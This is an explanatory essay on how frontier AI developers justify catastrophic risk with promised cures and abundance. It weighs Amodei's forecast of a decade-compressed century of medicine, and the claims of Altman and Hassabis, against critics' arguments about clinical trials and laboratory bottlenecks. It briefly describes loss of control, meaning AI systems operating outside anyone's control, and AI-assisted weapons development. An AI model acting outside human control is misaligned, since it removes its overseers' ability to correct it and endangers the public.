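# Frontier AI developers' promises of cures, abundance and faster science as a justification for catastrophic risk

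## What does it mean to justify a risk by its benefits?

The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) promise that it will cure diseases, spread wealth and speed up science. Several of their leaders also say it could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction. In September 2026, after a researcher resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a public warning, Axios asked in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, "Why are we racing toward a technology its own builders believe could destroy us?"

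A common justification for developing AI despite the risk of catastrophe is that it will do enormous good. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, expects "an era of maximum human flourishing", free of disease and poverty, according to The Week's *An AI model with superhuman intelligence could soon become reality*. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has studied AI for over 40 years, explains the companies' behavior differently. Fortune (2026) reported that he believes the chief executives of the main AI companies all want to "disarm" but that market forces prevent any of them from doing so alone.

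Russell's answer explains the race but doesn't justify it, just as a driver who says every other car is speeding has explained his own speeding without justifying it. Hassabis's answer could be a justification, if it is true. Anyone who uses it that way is making a net-benefit defence, which holds that a company may make and sell a hazardous product because the product does society more good than harm. Makers of drugs, cars and chemicals have long argued this way. It is a legitimate form of argument, but whether it succeeds depends on its premises.

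### The companies, their models and the dangers

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. The best known are Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta and Elon Musk's xAI (Grok). Chinese developers include Alibaba and DeepSeek.

A general model can do many kinds of task, such as writing text, producing images or operating a computer. Narrow AI does one kind, such as forecasting the weather. Some models are hard to classify. AlphaFold 3, for example, predicts the structures of biological molecules. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, counts it as general-purpose AI because people can adapt such models to several related tasks. Most people would call it narrow, since it cannot draft a letter or fix a program. Anyone who offers AlphaFold's successes as evidence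 for what Claude or ChatGPT will do in medicine is relying on the wider definition.

The definition of "frontier" is also a choice. California's law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and places the heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), whose contributors include Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and a co-lead from the University of Cambridge, defines the term by capability and sets no threshold. A very capable model trained with less computing power than California's threshold would meet only the Conference's definition.

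The danger that has drawn most attention is loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines this as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way for anyone to regain it. People could also use AI to help them commit mass killings, even if the AI remained under human control. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons.

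The remaining fear is that someone will use AI to seize power. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asks what a national security adviser should worry about if 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel laureate, appeared somewhere in the world around 2027. The 50 million stand for what he calls powerful AI, which would outdo Nobel laureates in most fields, work on its own for days or weeks and run in millions of copies. One of his worries is that a dictator or a "rogue corporate actor" might use such a workforce to dominate the world. The second possibility is uncomfortable for an AI company to raise, because that actor could be an AI developer.

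The word "catastrophe" covers very different amounts of harm. Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Seizure of power is not on the list. The World Internet Conference reserves the term for widespread, hardly reversible consequences that could threaten humanity's long-term survival. People in the field also quote a "p(doom)", their personal guess at the probability of disaster. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that some mean extinction by it and others mean the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. The whole human population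 is more than 100 million times larger than 50 casualties, so a stated probability of catastrophe is hard to interpret unless the speaker specifies which kind of catastrophe they mean.

### The argument and where critics attack it

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives the defence in a sentence. "Not building the technology deprives humanity of benefits", he writes, or else leaves AI in the hands of authoritarian powers. Spelled out, a full net-benefit defence has five premises:

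1. The product brings a benefit of size B.
2. Without the product, that benefit would not come, or would come later.
3. The product brings a harm of size H with probability p.
4. B is greater than p × H.
5. Whoever decides to go ahead has the right to decide.

The expected loss is p × H. For instance, a 10% chance of losing 1,000 lives is an expected loss of 100 lives. Strictly, B should be smaller too, because people who die in a catastrophe can't benefit from later cures. If the catastrophe came first and p were 10%, only nine-tenths of the benefit would count.

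Sceptics about the promised benefits doubt that science is short of intelligence, because experiments take time and many facts have to be observed, some over years. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) reports the view that an army of super-Einsteins might help surprisingly little. Michael Nielsen, a scientist who used to work on AI, disagrees. He expects superhuman AI to remove many of today's bottlenecks and run into new ones.

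Other critics accept the benefit but deny that it depends on this product. Perhaps narrow AI would deliver most of the cures, or a slower programme would deliver them somewhat later. One of the defence's own arguments supports this objection. Suppose Amodei is right that a rival would build the technology if his company did not, and that the rival is one year behind. Holding back would then avert little of the danger, but it would also delay cures by only one year, unless the rival kept them to itself. A defender who counts only the danger the company adds must also count only the benefit it adds, which removes most of B.

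Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, makes the different argument that a careful company which leads the field can pull its competitors towards safer habits, so that the world runs less risk than if the company did not exist. That may be true, but it is a claim about the probability of catastrophe, p, and does not depend on whether AI ever cures anyone.

The probability is also open to dispute, since nobody has a scientific method for finding it. Amodei objects to treating it as a fact of nature. He rejects the picture of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it. His objection is good, and it changes what the defence has to prove. In an invented example, building fast brings a benefit of 100 and a 10% chance of a harm of 500, so the expected loss is 50 and the net gain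 is 50. Building slowly brings a benefit of only 90, because some good is lost when a useful technology arrives later. But it cuts the chance of harm to 2%, so the expected loss is 10 and the net gain is 80. Both plans satisfy "B is greater than p × H", but the slow one is better. Showing that AI is better than no AI therefore does not justify any particular way of building it, and Amodei now argues for slowing down. He still calls a stop infeasible and undesirable, but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

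Nielsen himself worries that the two sides of the sum are linked. He doubts that deeper understanding of the world can give people more power to help without also giving them more power to harm. He quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that it is "never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". On this view even a perfectly obedient AI is dangerous, because it might obey a doomsday cult. If Nielsen is right, B and p × H tend to rise together, so a bolder promise is also evidence of a bigger hazard. For example, a system that understood disease well enough to cure most of it would also know a great deal about causing it. Amodei replies that the same systems, if directed well, will be among the best defences against careless or malicious AI. How far defence can keep up is an open question, and the answer may well differ between engineered pathogens and cyberattacks.

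Some people who accept every number in the comparison of B with p × H still object to it. One objection concerns whose good counts. Hendrycks (2026), in *Suicidal Compassion*, warns that utilitarians at AI companies, who judge acts by the total well-being they produce, imagine a cosmos full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to achieve it. If B includes enough happy machines, almost any value of p passes the test. A second objection is to using averages to judge a single gamble. An insurer can rely on expected losses because it takes thousands of separate bets, but humanity would take this one once and could not undo the result or try again.

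Justifying a risk to other people also requires the right to decide for them. In June 2025 Axios' *Behind the Curtain* asked its readers whether they would board a plane at the odds that AI's makers give, and then whether they would build one "and let others on at those odds". The second question is harder for a developer. A surgeon who is right that an operation would help is still not allowed to operate on a patient who refuses. Similarly, a company could be right about the benefit, the probability and the comparison, yet have no authority to act on them for everyone else. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raises this objection to Amodei's plan for slowing AI down, asking who should set the pace and whether the industry should police itself.

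### Four tests for a promised benefit

Much of the public argument has been about p. The benefit deserves the same scrutiny, and four tests that people already apply to ordinary products are enough to assess it.

A claim is concrete to the extent that it names a result, a quantity and a date, so that it could turn out wrong. "This pill lowers blood pressure by ten points within eight weeks" is more concrete than "This pill will transform heart health," which is too vague to be proven wrong.

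Attribution means working out how much of a gain the product caused, as opposed to other people, tools or trends. If the patients in a drug trial also gave up salt, researchers cannot credit the pill with the whole improvement.

The counterfactual baseline is what would have happened without the product. Most colds clear up within a week or two, so recovery in that time isn't evidence that a cold remedy worked. This test is easy to confuse with attribution, but a product can cause a benefit that would have happened without it. A new antibiotic may have cured every patient who took it, even though an older and cheaper one would have cured the same patients. If a new drug saves 100,000 lives a year and a rival would have arrived three years later, its maker can claim credit for 300,000 lives, but not for every life the drug ever saves.

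An independent check is a test of the claim by someone the claimant neither pays nor controls. Few people would take a new medicine based only on its manufacturer's leaflet.

California's SB 53 provides for more outside scrutiny of AI developers' claims about risk than of their claims about benefits. The legislators who passed it wrote that AI could bring advances in medicine, wildfire forecasting and climate science, and that policy should balance benefits against risks. But the law forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and has no equivalent ban for statements about benefits. Anthropic's voluntary measures also focus on risk. In September 2026 the company committed to giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can verify safety practices, report incidents and help assess whether models behave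 as intended. The evaluators' task does not include checking whether promised cures are on schedule.

### One sentence, several uses

A benefit claim is a developer's public statement that AI will bring a specific benefit. Such a claim can inspire people, sell products or shares, win support for a policy, or excuse a risk, and a single sentence can do all of these.

Amodei's promises about medicine are a fair example. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he says he described the good AI could do in an earlier essay to give people "something inspiring to fight for". In September 2026, he opened a proposal to governments and competitors by repeating the promise of cures. In the same text, he cited the benefits that would be lost without AI as a reason to build it. His company was then preparing to sell shares to the public while, as Karpf notes, "boasting about" a potential market of $30 trillion.

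The promises may be sincere even if they also serve a sales motive. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) makes a similar argument about the companies' warnings, which cynics read as a trick to raise share prices. It points out that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. Amodei says he began as a biologist and moved to AI in 2014, before Anthropic existed, because he thought it would become the best way to speed up the search for treatments. That history is good evidence that he means what he says, but not evidence about how many diseases AI will cure, or when.

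How a developer uses a promise matters more than why it makes the promise, because the use determines how much proof a listener may ask for. A promise meant to inspire need only describe a possible future. Investors who rely on a promise choose the gamble and can limit their stake. When a developer uses the promise to justify exposing other people to a risk of catastrophe, those people haven't chosen the gamble. The promised benefit, B, then needs a size, a date and a baseline before anyone can compare it with the expected harm, p × H.

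## How does Anthropic's chief executive argue that AI could fit a century of medicine into a decade?

In October 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay about what the world might look like "if everything goes right" with AI. He predicts that AI will let biology and medicine make the next 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten, which he calls the "compressed 21st century". He decides what to promise by asking what human scientists would have achieved over the century without AI, then moving the date forward.

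### From a country of geniuses to ten times the discoveries

The five to ten years begin when someone builds powerful AI. Such a system can do whatever a person can do through a computer, including ordering materials and directing laboratory staff. It has no body, but it can operate robots and instruments. It works 10 to 100 times as fast as a human, and its copies can work alone or in teams. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In 2024 he thought powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026, or take much longer.

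Amodei doesn't expect such a country to solve everything within days, because building hardware and running experiments take time. He writes that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust". He also rejects the sceptics' view that extra intelligence would add very little, though he says in a footnote that he doesn't find it crazy and that the economist Tyler Cowen and the journalist Matt Yglesias have raised it as a serious concern.

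To find the truth between these extremes he borrows an idea from economics. The marginal return to labour is what one more worker adds, and it depends on what else is available. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from another pilot. Amodei proposes to ask the same thing about intelligence: how much does being smarter help with this task, and how soon? He lists five things that can hold a very intelligent system back:

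- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the result of an earlier one.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** In a chaotic system small errors grow so quickly that even an enormous computer can see only slightly further ahead.
- **Human constraints.** Laws, habits and governments change slowly, and rules on clinical trials are one example.
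- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, and a chip can hold only so many transistors.

He expects these limits to slow progress most at first. Later the AI would find ways around some of them, for instance by inventing laboratory methods that replace slow animal experiments.

Amodei thinks the main obstacles in biology are slow experiments, poor data and complexity. He has in mind a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, gets robots or people to run them, and invents new ways of measuring things. Many biologists conclude that AI can only analyse the data it is given, so bad data will produce bad answers, which Amodei calls the most common misconception about his argument.

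Amodei estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year and that these discoveries drive more than half of the field's progress. Most of them are tools. His examples include CRISPR gene editing, mRNA vaccines, genome sequencing, and CAR-T therapy, which reprograms a patient's immune cells to attack a disease. He guesses that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. At ten times the current rate, five to ten years would produce 50 to 100 years of progress.

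He supports the guess with history. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill more than luck. Many could have come years earlier. Scientists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it for general gene editing. Successful projects were often small and unfashionable, so money alone doesn't explain them. Since most discoveries don't depend on one another, many teams could pursue them at once.

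Amodei estimates a tenfold speedup. He is "very skeptical" that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year, but he is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten. These views are consistent if experiments impose a fixed delay at the start, after which a huge number of projects can finish in parallel.

### The predictions and their conditions

From the compressed century Amodei derives a list of results that he expects, or hopes for, within five to ten years of powerful AI.

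| Area | Prediction | Amodei's reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | Reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infections | Fast-evolving, drug-resistant strains may hold out |
| Cancer | Deaths and new cases both down by 95% or more | Some rare, difficult cancers may persist |
| Genetic disease | Prevention of most cases, and cures for most people who already have one | Conditions that affect cells all over the body may come last |
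| Alzheimer's disease | Prevention, perhaps by simple means | Existing damage may be very hard to reverse |
| Lifespan | A doubling, to about 150 years | Nobody may be able to confirm it within the period |
| Mental illness | Cures for most of it | He is not an expert in psychiatry |
| Access | About half of AI's health benefits reach even the poorest countries | This needs a huge effort by charities, companies and governments |
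| Economic growth | 20% a year in the developing world | This is a "dream scenario" |

Amodei writes that he used no rigorous method for the medical list and that it will almost certainly be wrong in the details. He offers the whole essay as a starting point for a group of real experts. He is less confident in his predictions about economies than in those about inventions, and he sees no strong reason to think that AI will favour democracy or peace. Still, he gives dates for the medical results, which on what he calls an aggressive timeline would all come 7 to 12 years after the essay, between 2031 and 2036.

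Because he describes a world in which everything goes right, the list gives the benefit before any discount for the chance of catastrophe.

Amodei also explains in the essay that Anthropic talks more about risks than benefits partly because market forces make the technology and many of its benefits seem inevitable, unless the risks derail them. This is a sensible reason to work on safety, but it weakens any net-benefit defence that assumes the benefits depend on Anthropic.

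### Does ten times the discoveries mean ten times the progress?

Ten years would bring 100 years of progress only if all of biology sped up tenfold. Suppose major discoveries drive half of progress and ordinary research drives the rest. If AI speeds up the discoveries tenfold but doesn't speed up ordinary research, the overall speed is (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × 1), or 5.5 times today's. Ten years would then bring 55 years of progress, and five years would bring about 28.

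Amodei argues that everything else in biology and medicine "mostly follows" from the big discoveries, and that AI would do the ordinary research too. Both claims may be true, but his history of CRISPR is about big discoveries, so it isn't evidence that the slow work of turning them into treatments would also go ten times faster.

The history Amodei cites can be read in other ways. He attributes some delays to the scientific community's failure to support promising work, and gives the inventor of mRNA vaccines as an example. That delay belongs under human constraints on his own list, since a cleverer researcher without funding would also have had to wait. An AI company with money to spend could, however, back ideas that a grant committee had turned down. Some of the 25-year wait for CRISPR may have been a wait for data. According to McCarty's *Levers for Biological Progress*, a direct reply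 to Amodei's essay, sequencing a human genome cost $100 million in 2001 and $700 by 2021. Amodei's examples make it likely that more intelligence would speed up discovery, but they don't establish that the speedup would be tenfold rather than threefold or thirtyfold.

### Delay and volume

Faster discoveries still take time to become medicines. Suppose a new drug takes 12 years to get from the first idea to the pharmacy. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei wrote that drugs typically spend seven to eight years in the American or European regulatory pipeline. If trials and review take 7.5 years, discovery and laboratory work take the other 4.5. AI that does this early work ten times faster would cut it to about five months. The total would fall to just under eight years, making the whole process about 1.5 times faster.

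The number of drugs can grow much more than that. If AI finds 100 good candidates where people would have found ten, and there are enough patients, doctors and money to test them all at once, all 100 reach the end of the pipeline together. Patients would wait almost eight years and then receive many new treatments at once. Only candidates that AI found in the first two and a half years would get through within a decade, and none would get through within five years.

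How many rounds of drug development fit into ten years depends mainly on the trials:

| Scenario | Discovery (years) | Trials and review (years) | Total (years) | Complete rounds in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 4.5 | 7.5 | 12 | 0 |
| Discovery ten times faster | 0.45 | 7.5 | 7.95 | 1 |
| Trials and review also twice as fast | 0.45 | 3.75 | 4.2 | 2 |
| Trials and review in one year | 0.45 | 1 | 1.45 | 6 |

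The number of rounds matters because a first attempt at a hard disease usually disappoints, and the results in patients guide the next attempt. Amodei assumes "a few tries". He also assumes that a drug could get through in about a year, which matches the bottom row. With one round per decade, as in the second row, his forecast for the harder diseases would be very hard to meet.

Amodei defends the one-year figure by arguing that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life and has serious side effects, so researchers need huge trials to tell whether it helps. As a rule of thumb, a drug with twice the effect needs only about a quarter as many patients. Amodei points to the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which won approval in nine months, and thinks two months would have been possible. But the vaccines were a favourable case, because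 so many people were catching the virus that researchers soon had enough infections to compare.

In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, Ruxandra Teslo, a geneticist who co-founded a project to make trials more abundant, explains why other diseases differ. She separates the chance that a trial succeeds from the time it takes. About one in ten drugs that enter trials succeeds today. AI could raise that share greatly without shortening trials, because patients still need time to get better, get worse or develop side effects.

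Teslo's test case is osteoporosis, which weakens bones. Researchers have a rat model that predicts the human response unusually well, and 83.7% of final-stage osteoporosis trials succeed, against an average of about 57.8% for all diseases. So this field already has some of the ability to predict which drugs will work that AI is supposed to bring. Yet a final-stage trial costs between $500 million and $1 billion and typically follows 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, because researchers have to wait for enough of them to break bones. Investors have largely lost interest, and Teslo counts only two drugs left in late-stage development.

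Teslo attributes to Amodei a remark that trials will take one year. In the February 2026 interview that she criticises, the host, Dwarkesh Patel, asked him to suppose this. Amodei had said only that trials would go much faster than people are used to, "but not infinitely fast". Her criticism still applies, because the one-year figure appears in his essay.

Amodei seems right about the size of trials and Teslo about how long they take. A far better osteoporosis drug would need fewer patients, but researchers would still have to wait for people in the untreated group to break bones. A trial testing whether cancer patients stay in remission for five years takes at least five years, even if the drug works for everyone. The compressed century is therefore most believable for diseases where results show quickly, such as infections and some cancers, and least believable for ageing and the prevention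 of Alzheimer's disease, about which Amodei makes some of his boldest promises.

One way to shorten trials is to measure something that changes sooner. Regulators could approve an osteoporosis drug based on its effect on bone density, for example, if density reliably predicts fractures. Both Amodei and Teslo want more of these early markers. But Teslo notes that getting regulators to accept bone density took 12 years, and she blames scattered data, weak funding and an opaque procedure more than any gap in the science. AI could help find new markers, but it would need data from human trials, which run at today's speed.

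Running many trials side by side also costs money that companies may not have. Century of Bio's *AI Versus Eroom's Law* recounts how Ben Liu, who runs the drug developer Formation Bio, offered a promising drug from academia to a pharmaceutical company, which told him, "We already have more good drugs discovered than we can afford to prosecute." If that is typical, ten times as many candidates would mostly add to the drugs waiting for trials.

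### Cells, hands and missing data

Delays begin in the laboratory, where human cells divide about once a day and putting a new piece of DNA into cells can take a week of work. McCarty argues that many of the bottlenecks in biology are biophysical rather than computational. Scientists still can't predict whether a gene from a small plant will produce a working protein in the bacterium *E. coli* without trying it. Hundreds of *E. coli* genes have no known function, even though it is the most studied microbe.

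McCarty likes Amodei's vision and treats it as a call for better tools, such as cheaper DNA and faster-growing bacteria. One species from a salt marsh doubles every 9.4 minutes, while *E. coli* takes about 20. Amodei could reply that AI would help invent such tools. But McCarty thinks biologists need faster experiments and better measurements before they can train AI models good enough to transform the field.

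AlphaFold, the protein-structure system, is evidence both for and against Amodei's argument. He cites it as proof of principle, while admitting that it is a narrow tool in a narrow domain. Transformer, a publication about AI, wrote in August 2026 that AlphaFold worked so well because DeepMind had a large, clean collection of known protein structures to learn from, and scientists already knew how to check the answers. No such collection exists for cancer, which is more than 200 diseases. Researchers also can't simply watch a tumour cell evolve, because measuring what is inside a cell kills it.

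Amodei's answer to this objection is his virtual biologist, an AI that would order the experiments needed to produce any missing data. Progress would then be limited by how many robots or people could carry out those experiments. Jacob Kimmel, who runs the longevity company NewLimit, told Transformer that industrial robots still struggle with biology research, and that engineers cannot yet reproduce anything like the human hand. People could do the work on the AI's instructions, but the United States has only a little over 500,000 life scientists, by McCarty's count, and millions of AI copies would quickly run out of people to direct.

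People in a laboratory also notice things that nobody thought to measure. McCarty quotes Sam Rodriques, who heads the research organisation FutureHouse, on a project that kept failing for six months because a chemical was leaking from a rubber gasket. To catch such a fault, a robot would have to spot an unexpected oily film.

Few of these critics think AI is useless in medicine. Eric Kelsic, who runs the gene-therapy company Dyno Therapeutics, told Transformer that AI will not cure cancer by itself but will "absolutely" be a critical part of how people cure all disease. The cancer researcher Trey Ideker has a more modest forecast for the same years as Amodei's aggressive timeline. He told Fortune (2025) that by the early 2030s nearly every patient could get the best existing therapy for their particular tumour. That would save many lives but fall far short of eliminating most cancer.

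### Trends that stop short of the promises

Amodei often defends a bold prediction by saying that it continues an existing trend. Cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for several decades, so he concludes that people are on track to eliminate most cancer this century without AI. At 2% a year, the death rate would fall by 64% over 50 years and by 87% over 100, and it would take about 148 years to fall by Amodei's figure of 95%. Fitting a century of progress into a decade would therefore not be enough to reach 95% unless AI also beat the trend.

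The lifespan argument is weaker. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 in the twentieth century, so Amodei calls another doubling, to 150, "on trend". But if half of all children in a population died at five and everyone else died at 75, life expectancy would be 40. Saving all those children would raise it to 75 without any adult living longer. The real history was more complicated, but fewer child deaths explain much of the gain. Rich countries now have few child deaths left to prevent, so the next doubling would have to come from slowing aging.

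Amodei concedes that the methods would have to differ, but says in a footnote that he is willing to trust the statistical trend because human science would probably find some way to continue it. The trend gives a lifespan of 150 only if it is read as a doubling. If it is read as a gain of 35 years per century, it gives 110. His other evidence is that some drugs lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25% to 50% and that some turtles live for 200 years. The turtles show that an animal can live that long, but not that people could do so within ten years.

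A further problem with every prediction measured in years of human progress is that the amount of progress in a year can change. Drug development costs roughly double every nine years, according to a policy paper from OpenAI. If biomedical research is slowing down, the next 100 years without AI may bring less progress than the last 100 did, so compressing them into a decade would also bring less.

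For the economy, Amodei starts from an income of about $2,000 per person in sub-Saharan Africa and says that growth of 20% a year would raise it to China's current level in five to ten years. At that rate, $2,000 becomes about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten. China's income is around $13,000 per person, so ten years is nearly long enough, but five is far too short. The 20% is also growth of the whole economy, and the region's population grows by roughly 2.5% a year, so income per person would reach only about $9,700 after ten years.

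He adds that much of the rest of the developing world would overtake the current US GDP per person of about $75,000. At 20% annual growth, a country could do that in ten years only if it started at $12,100 or more, which rules out India and many others.

Even this arithmetic depends on Amodei's growth rate of 20% a year, twice the roughly 10% that the fastest East Asian economies managed in the late twentieth century. He adds 10% from better economic decisions, which AI would advise on, to 10% from the spread of new technology, but offers no calculation for either figure. He doubts that AI could plan an economy, though he reports in a footnote that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson pushed him towards more optimism about this by pointing out that large companies such as Walmart already know a great deal about their customers.

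### How he restated the claim in 2026

Amodei kept the forecast in 2026 but put more weight on what happens after the science. He told Patel in February that powerful AI would be the "starting gun" for curing diseases. He was at least 95% confident that such AI would arrive within ten years, and had a hunch, at about even odds, that it would arrive in one to three. Companies would then have to make the discoveries, manufacture the drugs, get them through regulators and deliver them to everyone. He expected this process to be faster than anything the world has seen, but thought its speed would still have limits.

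He gave polio as an example of a limit, because it still survives in some places after 50 years of vaccines. In 2024 he had cited it as a reason for hope, because campaigns had brought it below 100 cases a year. Both descriptions are fair, and together they suggest that the last stage of eradicating a disease depends less on intelligence than the first stage. This matters for his hope that half of AI's health benefits will reach the poorest countries within a decade.

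By June 2026 Amodei expected powerful AI if scaling laws, the pattern by which models improve with more computing power, held for another year or two. He now also warned that, without reform, AI will "simply jam or overload" the system for approving drugs. In 2024 he had thought trials were too slow but still compatible with radical change within five to ten years. His newer argument makes the benefits depend more openly on regulators, whom no AI developer controls.

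Amodei went further in an August post, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced. He called the claim that AI will cure cancer "more a cliche than it is inspiring" and said most people find it deceptive. He wrote that the most accurate criticism of AI companies is that "we haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world". Benzinga's *ChronicleBio Cofounder Fidji Simo Says AI Could Transform Disease Treatment* reports that Simo, who co-founded the biotechnology company ChronicleBio, called this point "spot on". She added that smarter models alone will not turn AI's potential into treatments.

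The essay's predicted decade begins only once powerful AI exists, so the lack of cures so far doesn't refute it. At the pace of the drug example above, a discovery that AI made at the end of 2026 would reach patients in about 2034, unless trials get faster.

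## What do the other developers promise, and could the promises be proved wrong?

Amodei gave most of his medical forecasts a number and a year, so they can be checked. The heads of the other leading AI companies promise benefits at least as large, but they seldom say how large or how soon. Their promises are therefore harder to prove wrong and harder to weigh against a risk.

### Altman's abundance

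Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave his fullest statement in *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025). He writes, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole that nothing can recross, and he uses "singularity" for a period in which AI changes the world faster and faster. He expects intelligence and energy to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. He thinks shortages of these two have been the main limits on progress, so with plenty of both and good governance, people could in theory have anything else.

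Altman describes several self-reinforcing processes. AI helps researchers build better AI, and the money it earns pays for more data centres. Once people have built the first million humanoid robots, those robots could mine the materials and run the factories that make more robots, and later build chip plants and data centres. If machines made the chips and buildings almost for free, running an AI would cost little more than its electricity. He concludes that "intelligence too cheap to meter" is well within grasp, a phrase that echoes a 1954 promise about nuclear power.

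His argument doesn't support that conclusion, because electricity is metered. If AI costs about as much as the power it uses, companies will charge for it as they charge for power. Altman now seems to expect this. Fortune (2026) reported that in March 2026 he pictured a future in which companies sell intelligence as a basic utility, like water or electricity.

The essay's claim about science is harder to prove wrong. Altman writes only that if AI can do a decade of research in a year (a tenfold speedup) or in a month (120-fold), "the rate of progress will obviously be quite different". Because this is conditional, it would be true even if AI never sped up research. His most exact figures are about the present. He writes that an average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 watt-hours of energy and a fifteenth of a teaspoon of water.

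Altman's essay drew criticism from people with quite different views of AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, accused Altman of telling readers that all will be fine when, by default, it won't be. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, in the pro-growth newsletter fasterplease, shares his hopes but raises the possibility that his timeline is too optimistic and too short. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) says the essay's central thesis is that AI is all upside. That is unfair, because Altman expects whole classes of jobs to disappear and wants developers to solve the problem of making AI do what people want before they spread superintelligence widely.

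### Bigger promises, fewer numbers

Altman used to be more specific. In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), he predicted that within five years computer programs would read legal documents and give medical advice. He also proposed taxing companies and land to pay every American adult a share of the new wealth, and calculated that the payment could reach about $13,500 a year within a decade. *The Gentle Singularity*, a later essay, omits that figure and says only that the world will grow rich quickly enough to consider policies it could never afford before.

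Altman (2024) wrote in *The Intelligence Age* that superintelligence might arrive in "a few thousand days". That would be 2030 if he meant two thousand days, and 2038 if he meant five thousand. He expected people eventually to fix the climate, set up a space colony and discover all of physics.

A year later Altman published "Abundant Intelligence", a post calling for industrial-scale investment to make AI as universal as electricity, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Aims to Make AI the New Internet*. He wrote that "maybe with 10 gigawatts of compute, AI can figure out how to cure cancer". Ten gigawatts is roughly the output of ten large nuclear reactors. The promise includes a figure for what OpenAI wants to build but none for what patients would get.

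By December 2026, Altman was promising faster progress. In a podcast reported in EconoTimes' *Sam Altman Says AI Could Compress Scientific Progress* (2026), he said AI could make one year of scientific work rival 100 to 1,000 years of progress, with teams of as many as 10,000 AI agents working on hard problems at the same time. The low end of that range, a century in a year, is ten times the lower speed in his 2025 essay and is the speed Amodei is "very skeptical" of for biology. Altman was speaking of science in general, so both men could be right if mathematics advanced much faster than biology, but readers can't treat their predictions as agreement between two experts.

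Altman has become more careful about medicine. In the same podcast he said that a drug candidate found within weeks would still have to go through trials, manufacturing and approval. In October he had hoped AI would identify a candidate treatment for a major disease within a couple of years, according to EconoTimes' *Sam Altman Hopes AI Will Produce Disease Treatment Candidate Within Years* (2026). This is a modest hope, since most candidates fail in trials. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, is less restrained. He expects the huge medical advances people are still waiting for within 12 to 18 months, according to TechSpot's November article *OpenAI president says AI could make death a choice* (2026).

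OpenAI's official plan, *Built for broad benefit*, by Altman and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), is vaguer than either. It sets three goals: an automated AI researcher, a faster-growing economy whose gains people share, and a "personal AGI" for everyone on Earth. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most mental work.) Altman and Pachocki compare AI to electricity and say that over the twentieth century the average lifespan rose by about 23 years and average income by about 50%, but they give no such figures for AI. The only date they give is March 2028, by which AI "may" be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's own research.

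Even the measure of success is uncertain. Economic growth usually means growth of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces. But Altman predicted in March that GDP might plummet in a "forever deflationary world", Fortune reported. That could make sense, because GDP counts what people pay. If AI gave everyone a free lawyer, people would be better off while the legal industry shrank. But then neither a rise in GDP, which would fit OpenAI's goal of faster growth, nor a fall, which would fit Altman's forecast, could prove the promise of abundance wrong. To test it, someone would have to choose another measure in advance, such as how many hours an average worker must work to pay for rent, food and medical care.

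In August 2026 Altman himself criticized a version of the promise, saying that some people in the field effectively offer the public a cure for all disease if it gives up its power over the future. He called this "a terrible sales pitch". The New World's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman slaps down... OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2026) compared this with his remark about 10 gigawatts and called it an apparent U-turn. But Altman objected to the bargain and didn't deny that the cures would come.

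### Hassabis, Zuckerberg and Musk

Demis Hassabis has made the boldest claim with a date. In April 2025 he told *60 Minutes* that AI might end all disease within the next decade or so, around 2035. He runs both DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, which Google's parent, Alphabet, founded in 2021 to design drugs with AI. His latest statement at Isomorphic is much more modest. In a November 2026 press release (Isomorphic Labs, 2026), he promises to move the company's first treatments towards clinical trials and "deliver tangible impact for patients".

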